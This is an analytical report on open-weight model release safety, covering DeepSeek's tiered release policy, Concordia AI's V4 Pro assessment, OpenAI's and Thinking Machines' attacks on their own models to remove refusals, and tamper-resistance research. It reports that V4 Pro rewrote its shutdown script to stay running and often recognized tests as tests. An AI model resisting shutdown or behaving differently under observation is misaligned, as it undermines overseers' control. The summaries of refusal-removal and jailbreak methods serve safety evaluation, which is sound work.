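DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with two reference sets, one of open-weight models and one of frontier models. ChinaTechNews describes the frontier models as the leading closed models available through an API. The press accounts don't name the models in either set.

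| Tier | Comparison with the reference models | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

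DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with a mediocre overall score could still be L3 for cyberattacks. Separate tiers are sensible because an attacker needs only one dangerous ability.

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it considers unacceptable, from version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Beijing safety organization Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 describes five kinds of red line, which depend on where someone deploys the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do.

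At L3, the remaining risk must be below the red line by a margin that DeepSeek has documented internally. A model that the company's experts judged to fall just short of enabling a small group to carry out a major cyberattack would not meet this requirement, because the estimate could be slightly wrong or the model could improve after release. DeepSeek doesn't set a numerical margin. It relies on expert judgment and, as ChinaTechNews points out, doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis. Outsiders would see the conclusion and the reasons for release in the model card, but would have to trust that the margin was large enough.

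If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it won't go ahead with the release. It could pause, choose a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that DeepSeek may invite outside experts. The policy also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that release them. This gives evaluators some protection from pressure to release a model, but people who work for DeepSeek still make the final decision.

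### A moving standard

The tiers mostly measure marginal risk, and they get looser as other developers release stronger models. For example, if the best open-weight model scored 60 on a measure of hacking ability and the best closed model scored 80, a DeepSeek model that scored 70 would be L2 and would need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a competitor then released an open-weight model that scored 72, DeepSeek's model would become L1 without any change to its weights. Similarly, an L3 model can drop to L2 when closed models improve.

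DeepSeek has partly anticipated the problem of risk building up across releases. 程 reports that DeepSeek's risk estimates must record a release's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the uncertainty in the estimate. The red lines also don't depend on what competitors have released. But the policy doesn't require a red-line analysis for L1 releases, so a long series of them, each a little behind the best open model of its day, could pass a fixed danger level without triggering an analysis.

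Meta's 2026 framework sets a more absolute standard, based on whether a model could be a material factor in a catastrophe. But DeepSeek's approach has a practical advantage because its evaluators can run the same tests on two models and compare the scores, while judging whether a model would materially contribute to an attack requires many assumptions about the attacker.

### Mitigations that last

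DeepSeek says that at L2 it will prioritize mitigations that remain effective after release. This is the part of the policy closest to tamper resistance.

DeepSeek says it checks the sources of its pretraining data and filters the text, uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the model safer, and puts guardrails around its hosted service. For open-weight releases, it adds a model card and license terms that cover the harms in the policy. After release, it monitors public reports and accepts feedback.

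Data filtering is the protection on this list most likely to withstand a determined attacker, if DeepSeek filters out dangerous knowledge and not just low-quality or offensive text. The accounts of the policy don't specify whether it does. They also don't mention any method of training the weights to resist tampering, although such a method would fit the L2 preference very well if it worked.

DeepSeek could also stage its releases by offering a model through its API first, watching how people misuse it, and publishing the weights later. That would give the company a chance to find a problem while it could still fix it. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, and outside testers found a problem in that time.

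None of the accounts describe a requirement for malicious fine-tuning, though Meta's 2026 framework calls for something close to it. The evaluations cover the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The special condition for open weights is testing without guardrails. A red-line analysis could include malicious fine-tuning, since it covers what an attacker could do, but the policy doesn't appear to require it.

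### The policy's disappearance

The policy's status is uncertain. On December 4, a day after DeepSeek posted the policy, 观察者网 reported that it was gone from the company's website and published screenshots of the page from both days. The outlet worked from copies that social media users had saved, and gave no reason for the removal.

ChinaTechNews published its account the next day and described the policy as current, without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek might have taken the document down to correct it, because it was posted too early, or because the company reconsidered after developers worried publicly that it was turning away from open weights. Until DeepSeek explains the removal or reposts the document, the document is good evidence of what the company was planning in December 2026 but not of rules it will follow.

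### Concordia AI's assessment

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an 84-page evaluation of the version of DeepSeek's main model launched on August 13. The assessment was commissioned, but DeepSeek had no say in the tests or findings, and it agreed on the fee with Concordia AI in advance. Concordia AI also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so it isn't a complete outsider to the company's approach, though its willingness to publish unflattering results is some reassurance.

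Concordia ran 36 evaluations. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) divides them into 16 tests of capability, 13 of the model's behavior and tendencies, and 7 of its resistance to attack. They covered the four areas in DeepSeek's policy, with biology and chemistry counted separately. The comparison models were DeepSeek's April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's closed model GPT 5.6 Sol.

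The capability results were fairly reassuring. V4 Pro was behind the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, and Concordia concluded that the model might make certain laboratory tasks easier for people who lacked the relevant knowledge.

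The safety results depended heavily on DeepSeek's guardrails:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewrote a shutdown script to stay on, without guardrails | 40% of relevant cases |
| Rewrote a shutdown script to stay on, with guardrails | 12% of relevant cases |
| Fall in safety scores under jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers | About 40 to 65 points out of 100 |
| Improvement in resistance to attacks from adding guardrails | 18.2 to 47.3 points |

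The last two ranges cover several risk areas, so the difference between them doesn't show how much protection remained. The guardrails helped most in biology. V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models with the guardrails on, but broke safety rules much more often without them. Stan notes that the American research group FAR.AI had also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier test.

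Concordia often saw signs that the model recognized shutdown tests as tests. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports such signs in 80 percent of the runs without guardrails. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse in real use. The difference between 40 and 12 percent still shows that the guardrails changed the model's behavior in this setting.

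Concordia warns that "lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk", and its main concern about V4 Pro was the weakness of the model's safeguards. DeepSeek's tiers don't measure safeguards. If DeepSeek's reference sets resembled Concordia's, V4 Pro would probably be L1 in every area despite this weakness, and the company could release the weights after a standard assessment.

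### Without guardrails and after retraining

Testing an open-weight model without guardrails is an improvement because it measures the model as a careless or uninterested user would run it, with no filter on prompts or answers. But a malicious user with the weights can also do things like retrain the model. Concordia tested V4 Pro by prompting it through an API, and its summary doesn't report any retraining.

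The most obvious modification is to remove the refusals. V4 Pro without guardrails still has whatever refusal training DeepSeek gave it, and the tests measured how well that training held up against clever prompts. Someone who fine-tunes the model doesn't need a clever prompt for each request, so a fall of 40 to 65 points is a poor guide to the worst case.

Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Concordia checked its capability test logs for refusals, which helps identify affected results, but testing a helpful-only version would have given a more accurate measurement.

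Retraining can also add skill. As with Meta's CWM, V4 Pro's scores don't show how it would compare with other models after the same dangerous training. DeepSeek's policy would put two models with equal scores in the same tier, even if one would gain much more skill from retraining.

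## Tests in which developers attacked their own models

Two American companies, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, stripped the safeguards from copies of their own open-weight models to help them decide whether to release the originals. OpenAI described its attack on gpt-oss in detail in August 2025. It tried both to remove the model's refusals and to give it dangerous skills. Thinking Machines gave a much shorter account of its attack on the Inkling models in 2026.

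### What OpenAI shipped

Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* reports that OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b after several delays for further safety testing. gpt-oss-20b runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Both models use the Apache 2.0 license, as Muse Glimmer does, and have a separate usage policy.

OpenAI filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data, especially hazardous biology, and then trained the models to refuse unsafe requests using deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the company's safety policies and has it reason about them before answering. OpenAI found that the models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, one of its hosted models at the time. They were worse than o4-mini at following a business's instructions when a user tried to override them, so a business that relies on such instructions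 to block misuse gets less protection. OpenAI points out that the business can fine-tune the model to resist jailbreaks better, though attackers can fine-tune it too.

OpenAI did not penalize the models for "bad thoughts" in their written reasoning, because it had found that a model punished for them can learn to hide them and still misbehave. The reasoning may therefore include content that breaks OpenAI's policies, so the company tells businesses to filter the reasoning before showing it to users.

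In October 2025, OpenAI released guard models called gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes as its earlier gpt-oss models. A business gives the classifier a written policy and some text, and the classifier decides whether the text breaks the policy and explains why. For example, a gaming forum could use it to flag posts about cheating. The business can change the policy without retraining the classifier (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). OpenAI later supplied some ready-made policies, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

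The classifiers are useful but far from perfect. One of OpenAI's internal tests required a classifier to match the correct labels under several policies at once. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded 46.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 43.2 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. Like Meta's Llama Guard, it protects only the systems whose operators choose to install it.

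### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues attacked gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity, the two areas where they thought fine-tuning might make it seriously dangerous. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks whether a model can speed up AI research. The team left that area out because gpt-oss was far from the policy's threshold and seemed unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

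OpenAI's simulated attacker has the skills and the seven-figure computing budget described earlier, but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The limit is reasonable because anyone who could build an equivalent model wouldn't need OpenAI's. To simulate the attack, OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few real attackers have training software this good. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward.

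The team published only a general description of the method and kept the modified weights private. It tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, so some of its figures differ slightly from those in the model card, which are for the released version.

### Removing the refusals

The team began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Afterward, the model refused almost none of them and still did well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

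A model's refusals can hide much of its ability. On a biology test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the team removed the refusals and trained the model further, it beat the expert baseline of about 20 percent.

### Biology

For the biology attack, the team continued the reinforcement learning with a web browser and biology data from public, internal and synthetic sources. It then compared the resulting model with a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

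| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
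| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80 percent in the second row, for example, is the score for the experts' most common answers. OpenAI reports that every model it tested beat 63 percent, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile. The model card also ranks o3 first on this test, but the paper does not.

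The models did worst at finding mistakes in lab procedures. On ProtocolQA, they all scored below the median expert, who got 42 percent. This may be an obstacle for a novice, who would have trouble telling when an experiment had gone wrong and why.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and attacked the model by hand, and found that the fine-tuned model generally did better than DeepSeek R1 but was less reliable and gave less depth than o3.

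Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing refusals and to browsing. This is a little worrying because a poorer attacker could copy these parts of the attack most easily. Removing refusals is cheap, and OpenAI had already trained the released model to use a browser. The specialist biology training seems to have added less, even though it needed data that a novice would struggle to put together.

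The team also tried asking many copies of the model the same question and taking the most common answer. This didn't improve the scores.

### Hacking

For the cyber attack, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges. The model had a computer terminal with standard security tools and a browser that blocked websites containing the solutions. The team kept a set of professional-level challenges out of training for the final test.

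After the training, the score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In the model card, the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The harder tests used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. OpenAI rated four of the ranges easy and one medium. Every model, including o3, scored 0 percent without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some success with hints, while the model card records none.

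This attack achieved less than the biology one, partly because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so the team had no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74 percent of attempts and found useful information in only 4 percent. In most failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with security knowledge.

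The team tried a few other ways to raise the scores. It fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a more capable internal model, and it had gpt-oss generate several possible next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also just keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts it would take to reach a given success rate by fitting this curve to their results:

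success rate after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α describes how much the attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, each new attempt adds less to the overall chance of success, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. For example, if *p* is 1 percent, it takes about 138 independent attempts to reach a 75 percent chance of at least one success, but about 470 if α is 0.8.

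The team estimated that reaching 75 percent on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. This is an extrapolation, so the true number could be quite different. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-resourced attacker could make several hundred attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for vulnerabilities. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would be more likely to attract attention.

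### The release decision

OpenAI used these results to assess whether an attacker could make gpt-oss dangerous enough to cross a capability threshold, and whether releasing it would make open-weight models as a group much more dangerous in biology.

The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both biology and cybersecurity, even after the attack.

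This conclusion largely addresses the problem that attackers can remove a model's refusals. If a copy with no refusals and extra training in dangerous subjects is still below High, an attacker who removes the safeguards won't raise the model to High. OpenAI could therefore release gpt-oss without claiming that its refusal training would survive an attack.

OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with rivals to test marginal risk, or how much the release would add to what attackers could already do. It concluded that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any fine-tuning, and it therefore expected the release to add little.

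At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while testing was still going on, and OpenAI added them to its own comparison and found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Because two other companies had already published these models' weights, the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss had fallen.

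Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the ICLR 2026 version, they instead conclude that the net new harm from the release is "limited", but warn that small increases could eventually add up to a dangerous level.

### How well the reasoning holds up

Wallace and colleagues list several weaknesses in the study. They don't all point in the same direction.

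The most obvious flaw in the comparison is that the team didn't fine-tune the rival models. It also gave them less help from tools, though it tried to estimate the effect of browsing by testing a Perplexity product that seemed to be based on DeepSeek R1. These differences bias the comparison against gpt-oss. If an unmodified rival already matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss, fine-tuning the rival can only make the best alternative stronger, since an attacker could still use the unmodified version. The true marginal risk from this kind of attack is therefore probably smaller than the results suggest.

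That argument doesn't cover TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss significantly beat all three rivals even before the attack. This test uses procedures that scientists had carried out themselves and that weren't available online, so it may be closer to real laboratory work than the other tests. A fair comparison might have closed the gap, but the study can't establish that.

The paper's wording is also a bit more cautious than the model card's. OpenAI compares unmodified rivals with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in the card. Wallace and colleagues write that another open-weight model scored at or near gpt-oss on most tests, but they mean gpt-oss before the attack and without a browser. A determined attacker would use the fine-tuned version with a browser, which they describe as generally the most capable of the open-weight models they tested.

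The other weaknesses make gpt-oss look safer than it might be. The training data were fairly small and left out many skills. For example, the hacking data included plenty of cryptography but no real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. The scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) were also simple. Other researchers had already improved hacking performance by having one model keep track of a task and hand parts of it to other models. The same approach could plausibly help gpt-oss, which used its time and tools poorly.

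Wallace and colleagues also didn't add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They think doing so might have improved the model more than reinforcement learning alone, because many dangerous abilities depend on knowledge as well as reasoning. An attacker with a million dollars could try this, so it is a significant omission from a study of the worst case.

These problems mostly affect the claim that gpt-oss stayed below High. They could also affect the comparison with rivals, because a better attack might have improved gpt-oss more than the others. To find out, OpenAI would have had to mount a serious attack on every model, and Wallace and colleagues say they didn't have the capacity.

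Test scores also leave out how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics card, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. A model that far more people can run and fine-tune adds more risk than another with the same biology score. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a factor they didn't measure.

Still, OpenAI's study is much stronger evidence than a test of the released model alone, which is all that Meta reported for Code World Model. The gpt-oss results give a reasonable estimate of what a capable team could do in 2025 with the data and tools OpenAI chose. I am more confident in the comparison with rivals than in the claim that no attacker within the stated budget could have reached High.

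### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticize the method before finishing the study. They saw an early draft, details of the training data, and results from a similar attack on o4-mini. According to the model card, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent.

METR, which made 17 of these recommendations and considered six of them urgent, published its own account in October 2025. The figures in its summary add up to eight adopted recommendations, one fewer than OpenAI reported. The difference may be because METR counted one urgent recommendation as only partly addressed.

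Several of METR's requests concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. o3 was close to the High threshold in biology, so a mistake in this test could have affected whether OpenAI considered a model High.

OpenAI fixed ProtocolQA, which had been overestimating performance, and reran all the models. It also added training data on spotting errors in lab procedures so that the attack would target gpt-oss's main weakness. As a further check, it built TroubleshootingBench, and o3 scored below the expert threshold on that test too.

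After METR's review, OpenAI also described the assumed attacker more clearly, showed whether more attempts or computing time improved the scores, and reported results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. Those results let readers tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or refusals.

OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from the reviewers. It didn't use more elaborate scaffolds in all of its tests, because it had tried them in some and expected little further gain. It also kept ProtocolQA in the assessment, although a reviewer wanted to drop it because it covers real-world troubleshooting imperfectly.

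The remaining suggestion was to measure how well an attacker could do by combining models. A closed model might be better at most steps of a task but refuse a few, which an open-weight model could then complete. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless questions in most of its biology tests, so testing combinations on them wouldn't reveal much. That is a fair objection to using those tests, but an open-weight model that is weaker overall could still add risk by completing the steps a stronger model refuses.

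METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High threshold, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or its reasons for choosing them. Outsiders therefore can't check how far the fine-tuned gpt-oss or o3 was from High, although they can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss usually scored below o3.

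This matters more because the margin may have been small. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average, and METR describes o3 as close to the threshold. OpenAI had also treated another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a month before releasing gpt-oss.

METR had limited scope to investigate any of this. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this approval didn't change its conclusions, though METR removed a reference to the earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

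METR reviewed the method and results but didn't run its own attack. It also didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights or whether the company had set the right threshold.

The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could start from that version without paying for the training. The seven-figure budget is a reasonable limit for one attacker working alone, but less reasonable for attackers who might build on others' work.

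### The results after more than a year

The gpt-oss weights haven't changed since August 2025, but the methods for eliciting the models' capabilities have. OpenAI cautioned at the time that the models' hacking scores were probably lower bounds, since better scaffolds or training could raise them considerably. Google's Project Naptime had already shown that better tools alone can substantially raise a model's scores.

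The models available to an attacker have improved too. OpenAI's team tried to teach gpt-oss with solutions from a precursor of o3, and it didn't work. Someone trying this now could use solutions from a much stronger model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the model Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, which is above High. Attackers can't download Astra, but the best open-weight models are also much stronger than those of August 2025.

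The 2025 study therefore doesn't prove that gpt-oss is still below High under the best attack available today. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with current tools, so we don't know how much the scores would rise.

The conclusion about marginal risk has held up better. An attacker with enough hardware can now start from a stronger model, such as Kimi K3. Even someone with a single graphics card can use a newer small model like Muse Glimmer, whose biology scores are similar to those Meta reported for gpt-oss-120b. Improved attacks on gpt-oss matter less when an attacker could apply them to a better model.

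OpenAI has released other open weights since then, but apparently no general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. The first were the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company made them from gpt-oss without adding biology or cybersecurity data, so it relied on the original worst-case study instead of running a new one. That seems reasonable, because an attacker would gain little by starting from a classifier when the original model was available.

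The other release was Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 22. It has 1.5 billion parameters and finds personal information in text, such as names, addresses and passwords, so users can remove it. OpenAI designed it to label text, not write it, so it isn't a useful comparison for the risks of gpt-oss. The main releases OpenAI listed from late September to early November 2026 were new versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, none described as open-weight.

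### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, 2026. It has 975 billion parameters, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and accepts text, images and audio, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026). The company later added Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters. Even a compressed version of the larger model needs about 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so few people can run it at home.

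Thinking Machines wants people to fine-tune Inkling for their own work, and it sells a service called Tinker for fine-tuning models. Testing only the original version would therefore miss much of the model's intended use, as well as what an attacker might do with it.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing. The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, whether the models could apply it in realistic settings, and harmful requests more generally, including requests to models that can use tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Inkling and Inkling-Small performed in line with other open-weight models on all of these tests.

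The company also gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling:

| Organization | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including on self-harm and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Weapons-related and hacking abilities |
| Apollo Research | Loss of control, including scheming and sabotage |

The outside testers found no abilities in Inkling that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed. In tests of its safeguards, they didn't find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models.

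Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and ran these helpful-only versions through its weapons and hacking tests. It did this because, in its words, "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". It found that the helpful-only versions provided no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

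Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, could make dangerous abilities easier to use. This is a sensible addition because gpt-oss worked only with text, which OpenAI had noted limited its usefulness in a laboratory.

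### Comparing the two attacks

Thinking Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for testing fine-tuning, but it seems to have used only part of it.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling and Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Training to remove refusals | Yes; refusals fell to near 0% | Yes; remaining refusal rate undisclosed |
| Training to add dangerous skill | Yes, in biology and hacking | None reported |
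| Assumed computing budget | Seven figures in US dollars | Undisclosed |
| Comparison models | o3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 | Unnamed open-weight models |
| Dangerous-capability scores | Published | Undisclosed |
| Absolute standard | Below OpenAI's High threshold | None stated |
| Outside work on the attack | SecureBio tested a fine-tuned copy; three reviewers criticized the method | None reported |

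The biggest difference is that Thinking Machines describes training its models to comply, but not to be better at biology or hacking. It calls this a study of "worst-case capabilities", which is too strong for a test that only removes refusals. An attacker who also trained Inkling on specialist data might produce a more capable model than the one tested.

OpenAI's results suggest that this omission may not matter much. Most of the biology gains for gpt-oss came from removing refusals and using a browser, and the extra hacking training did almost nothing. But this evidence comes from one model, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Inkling is about eight times as large and can read images, so it might respond differently. Thinking Machines also doesn't say whether the helpful-only versions had a browser during the tests.

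Outside testing covered more risks for Inkling than for gpt-oss. For gpt-oss, SecureBio and METR concentrated on the most severe risks, while Inkling's testers also looked at self-harm, child safety and whether the model might scheme against its users. However, Thinking Machines doesn't report giving any of those testers the helpful-only versions. If FAR.AI tested only the ordinary Inkling, no outsider checked the company's most important claim about tampering. SecureBio, by contrast, worked with a copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be dangerous.

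Thinking Machines also leaves out details readers would need to check its conclusion. It doesn't name the weapons and hacking tests, give any scores from them, or identify the models it used for comparison. "Comparable to existing open-weight models" could mean slightly below the strongest one or slightly above an average one, which would imply very different marginal risks. The company also doesn't explain how it fine-tuned the models or how much computing power it used. It could disclose the scores and the amount of computing power without giving an attacker much help, as OpenAI did.

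The two companies also used different standards for release. OpenAI asked whether the modified gpt-oss crossed an absolute threshold, whose level it didn't publish. Thinking Machines based its conclusion on marginal risk alone. It argued that people could already download models at least as strong as Inkling in the dangerous areas, and that defenders were already dealing with them. That may well be true, since Kimi K3 and other strong models came out around the same time, but a purely marginal standard sets no fixed limit on how dangerous a released model can be.

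Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier, and that what it has published isn't a complete release standard. It plans to publish a more detailed framework, including the conditions under which it would stop a release. It hasn't said what result would have led it to keep Inkling's weights private.

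## Experiments that train resistance into the weights

OpenAI and Thinking Machines assumed that an attacker could remove the refusals from their models, and measured what the models could do without them. Academic researchers have been trying to make safeguards that are harder to remove. They want developers to be able to publish weights that people can fine-tune for ordinary work, but that stay safe, or stop working, when someone trains them to do harm. They have proposed dozens of methods, most of which did well in their inventors' tests but much worse when other people tested them.

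### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues expected the weights of strong models to become public eventually, through releases or leaks. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), they set out the idea that the weights themselves should be as harmless as possible when that happened.

A pretrained model is useful because it gives people a head start. Someone who wants a program to sort legal documents can adapt an existing model with a few hundred examples and doesn't need to train one from nothing. An attacker gets the same head start. Henderson and colleagues proposed taking it away for chosen harmful tasks and leaving it in place for everything else, which they called task blocking. They measured the head start like this:

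head start with *n* examples = best score from the pretrained model − best score from a model with random weights

The attacker's head start is the pretrained model's score minus the score of a randomly initialized model, after the attacker has trained each on *n* examples and tried the same range of training settings. If the pretrained model reaches 80 percent and the random one reaches 60, for example, the head start is 20 points. If the head start is zero or below, the attacker would do at least as well starting from scratch. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version that measures the computing power an attacker saves, but they didn't test it.

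The training method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and trains a copy of the model on the harmful task. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that a copy trained this way would do worse on that task, and also trains the original on a desired task so that it keeps its other abilities. This is a form of meta-learning, which prepares a model for later training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to help a model learn new tasks quickly, but here the developer uses it to make the harmful task harder to learn.

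Henderson and colleagues tested this method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful one was to identify their gender. They replaced all the pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned the harmful task from ten examples. The simulated attacker tried 50 combinations of training settings, and the researchers repeated this search six times. The blocked model gave the attacker almost no advantage over starting from scratch. Simulating 16 training steps was enough to achieve this, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000. An older method, which removed gender information from the model without simulating any later training, made no visible difference.

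This was a good result, but the case was very easy because the developer knew the harmful task in advance, had labeled data for it, and had to preserve only one useful ability. But "help with biological weapons" isn't a single labeled task, and people expect a language model to do thousands of other things. Henderson and colleagues called the work a first step and warned against overconfidence in it.

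### How TAR works

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied nested training loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, using a method they called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). One version is meant to keep attackers from getting weapons-related knowledge from the model, and another is meant to make its refusals withstand tampering.

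For the knowledge version, the developer begins with an ordinary safeguard that doesn't need to survive tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to produce random-looking activations on dangerous text and to process other text as before. Its score on dangerous biology questions fell to about the level of guessing, but fine-tuning could easily reverse this.

The developer then runs the inner loop, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how dangerous the copy has become and changes the original weights to make the attack less successful. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times, with several kinds of simulated attack.

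In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

λ₁ · E[*S*(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *R*(θ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights that the developer will publish |
| attack(θ) | The weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them |
| *S* | A loss that is high when the attacked model is dangerous |
| E | The average over the simulated attacks |
| *R* | A loss that is high when the original model has lost general ability |
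| λ₁, λ₂ | How much weight the developer gives to resistance and to general ability |

*R* has two parts. The first is the usual measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The second is the squared distance between the model's internal activations on that text and those it had before this stage of training. This second part discourages the model from changing how it handles harmless material.

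The choice of *S* mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept going would still have succeeded. They got better results by rewarding entropy, which is high when a model spreads its guesses evenly over all possible next words. After enough training, the attacked copy stayed close to pure guessing for the whole simulated attack. For the version that protects refusals, *S* is instead low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

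### A toy update

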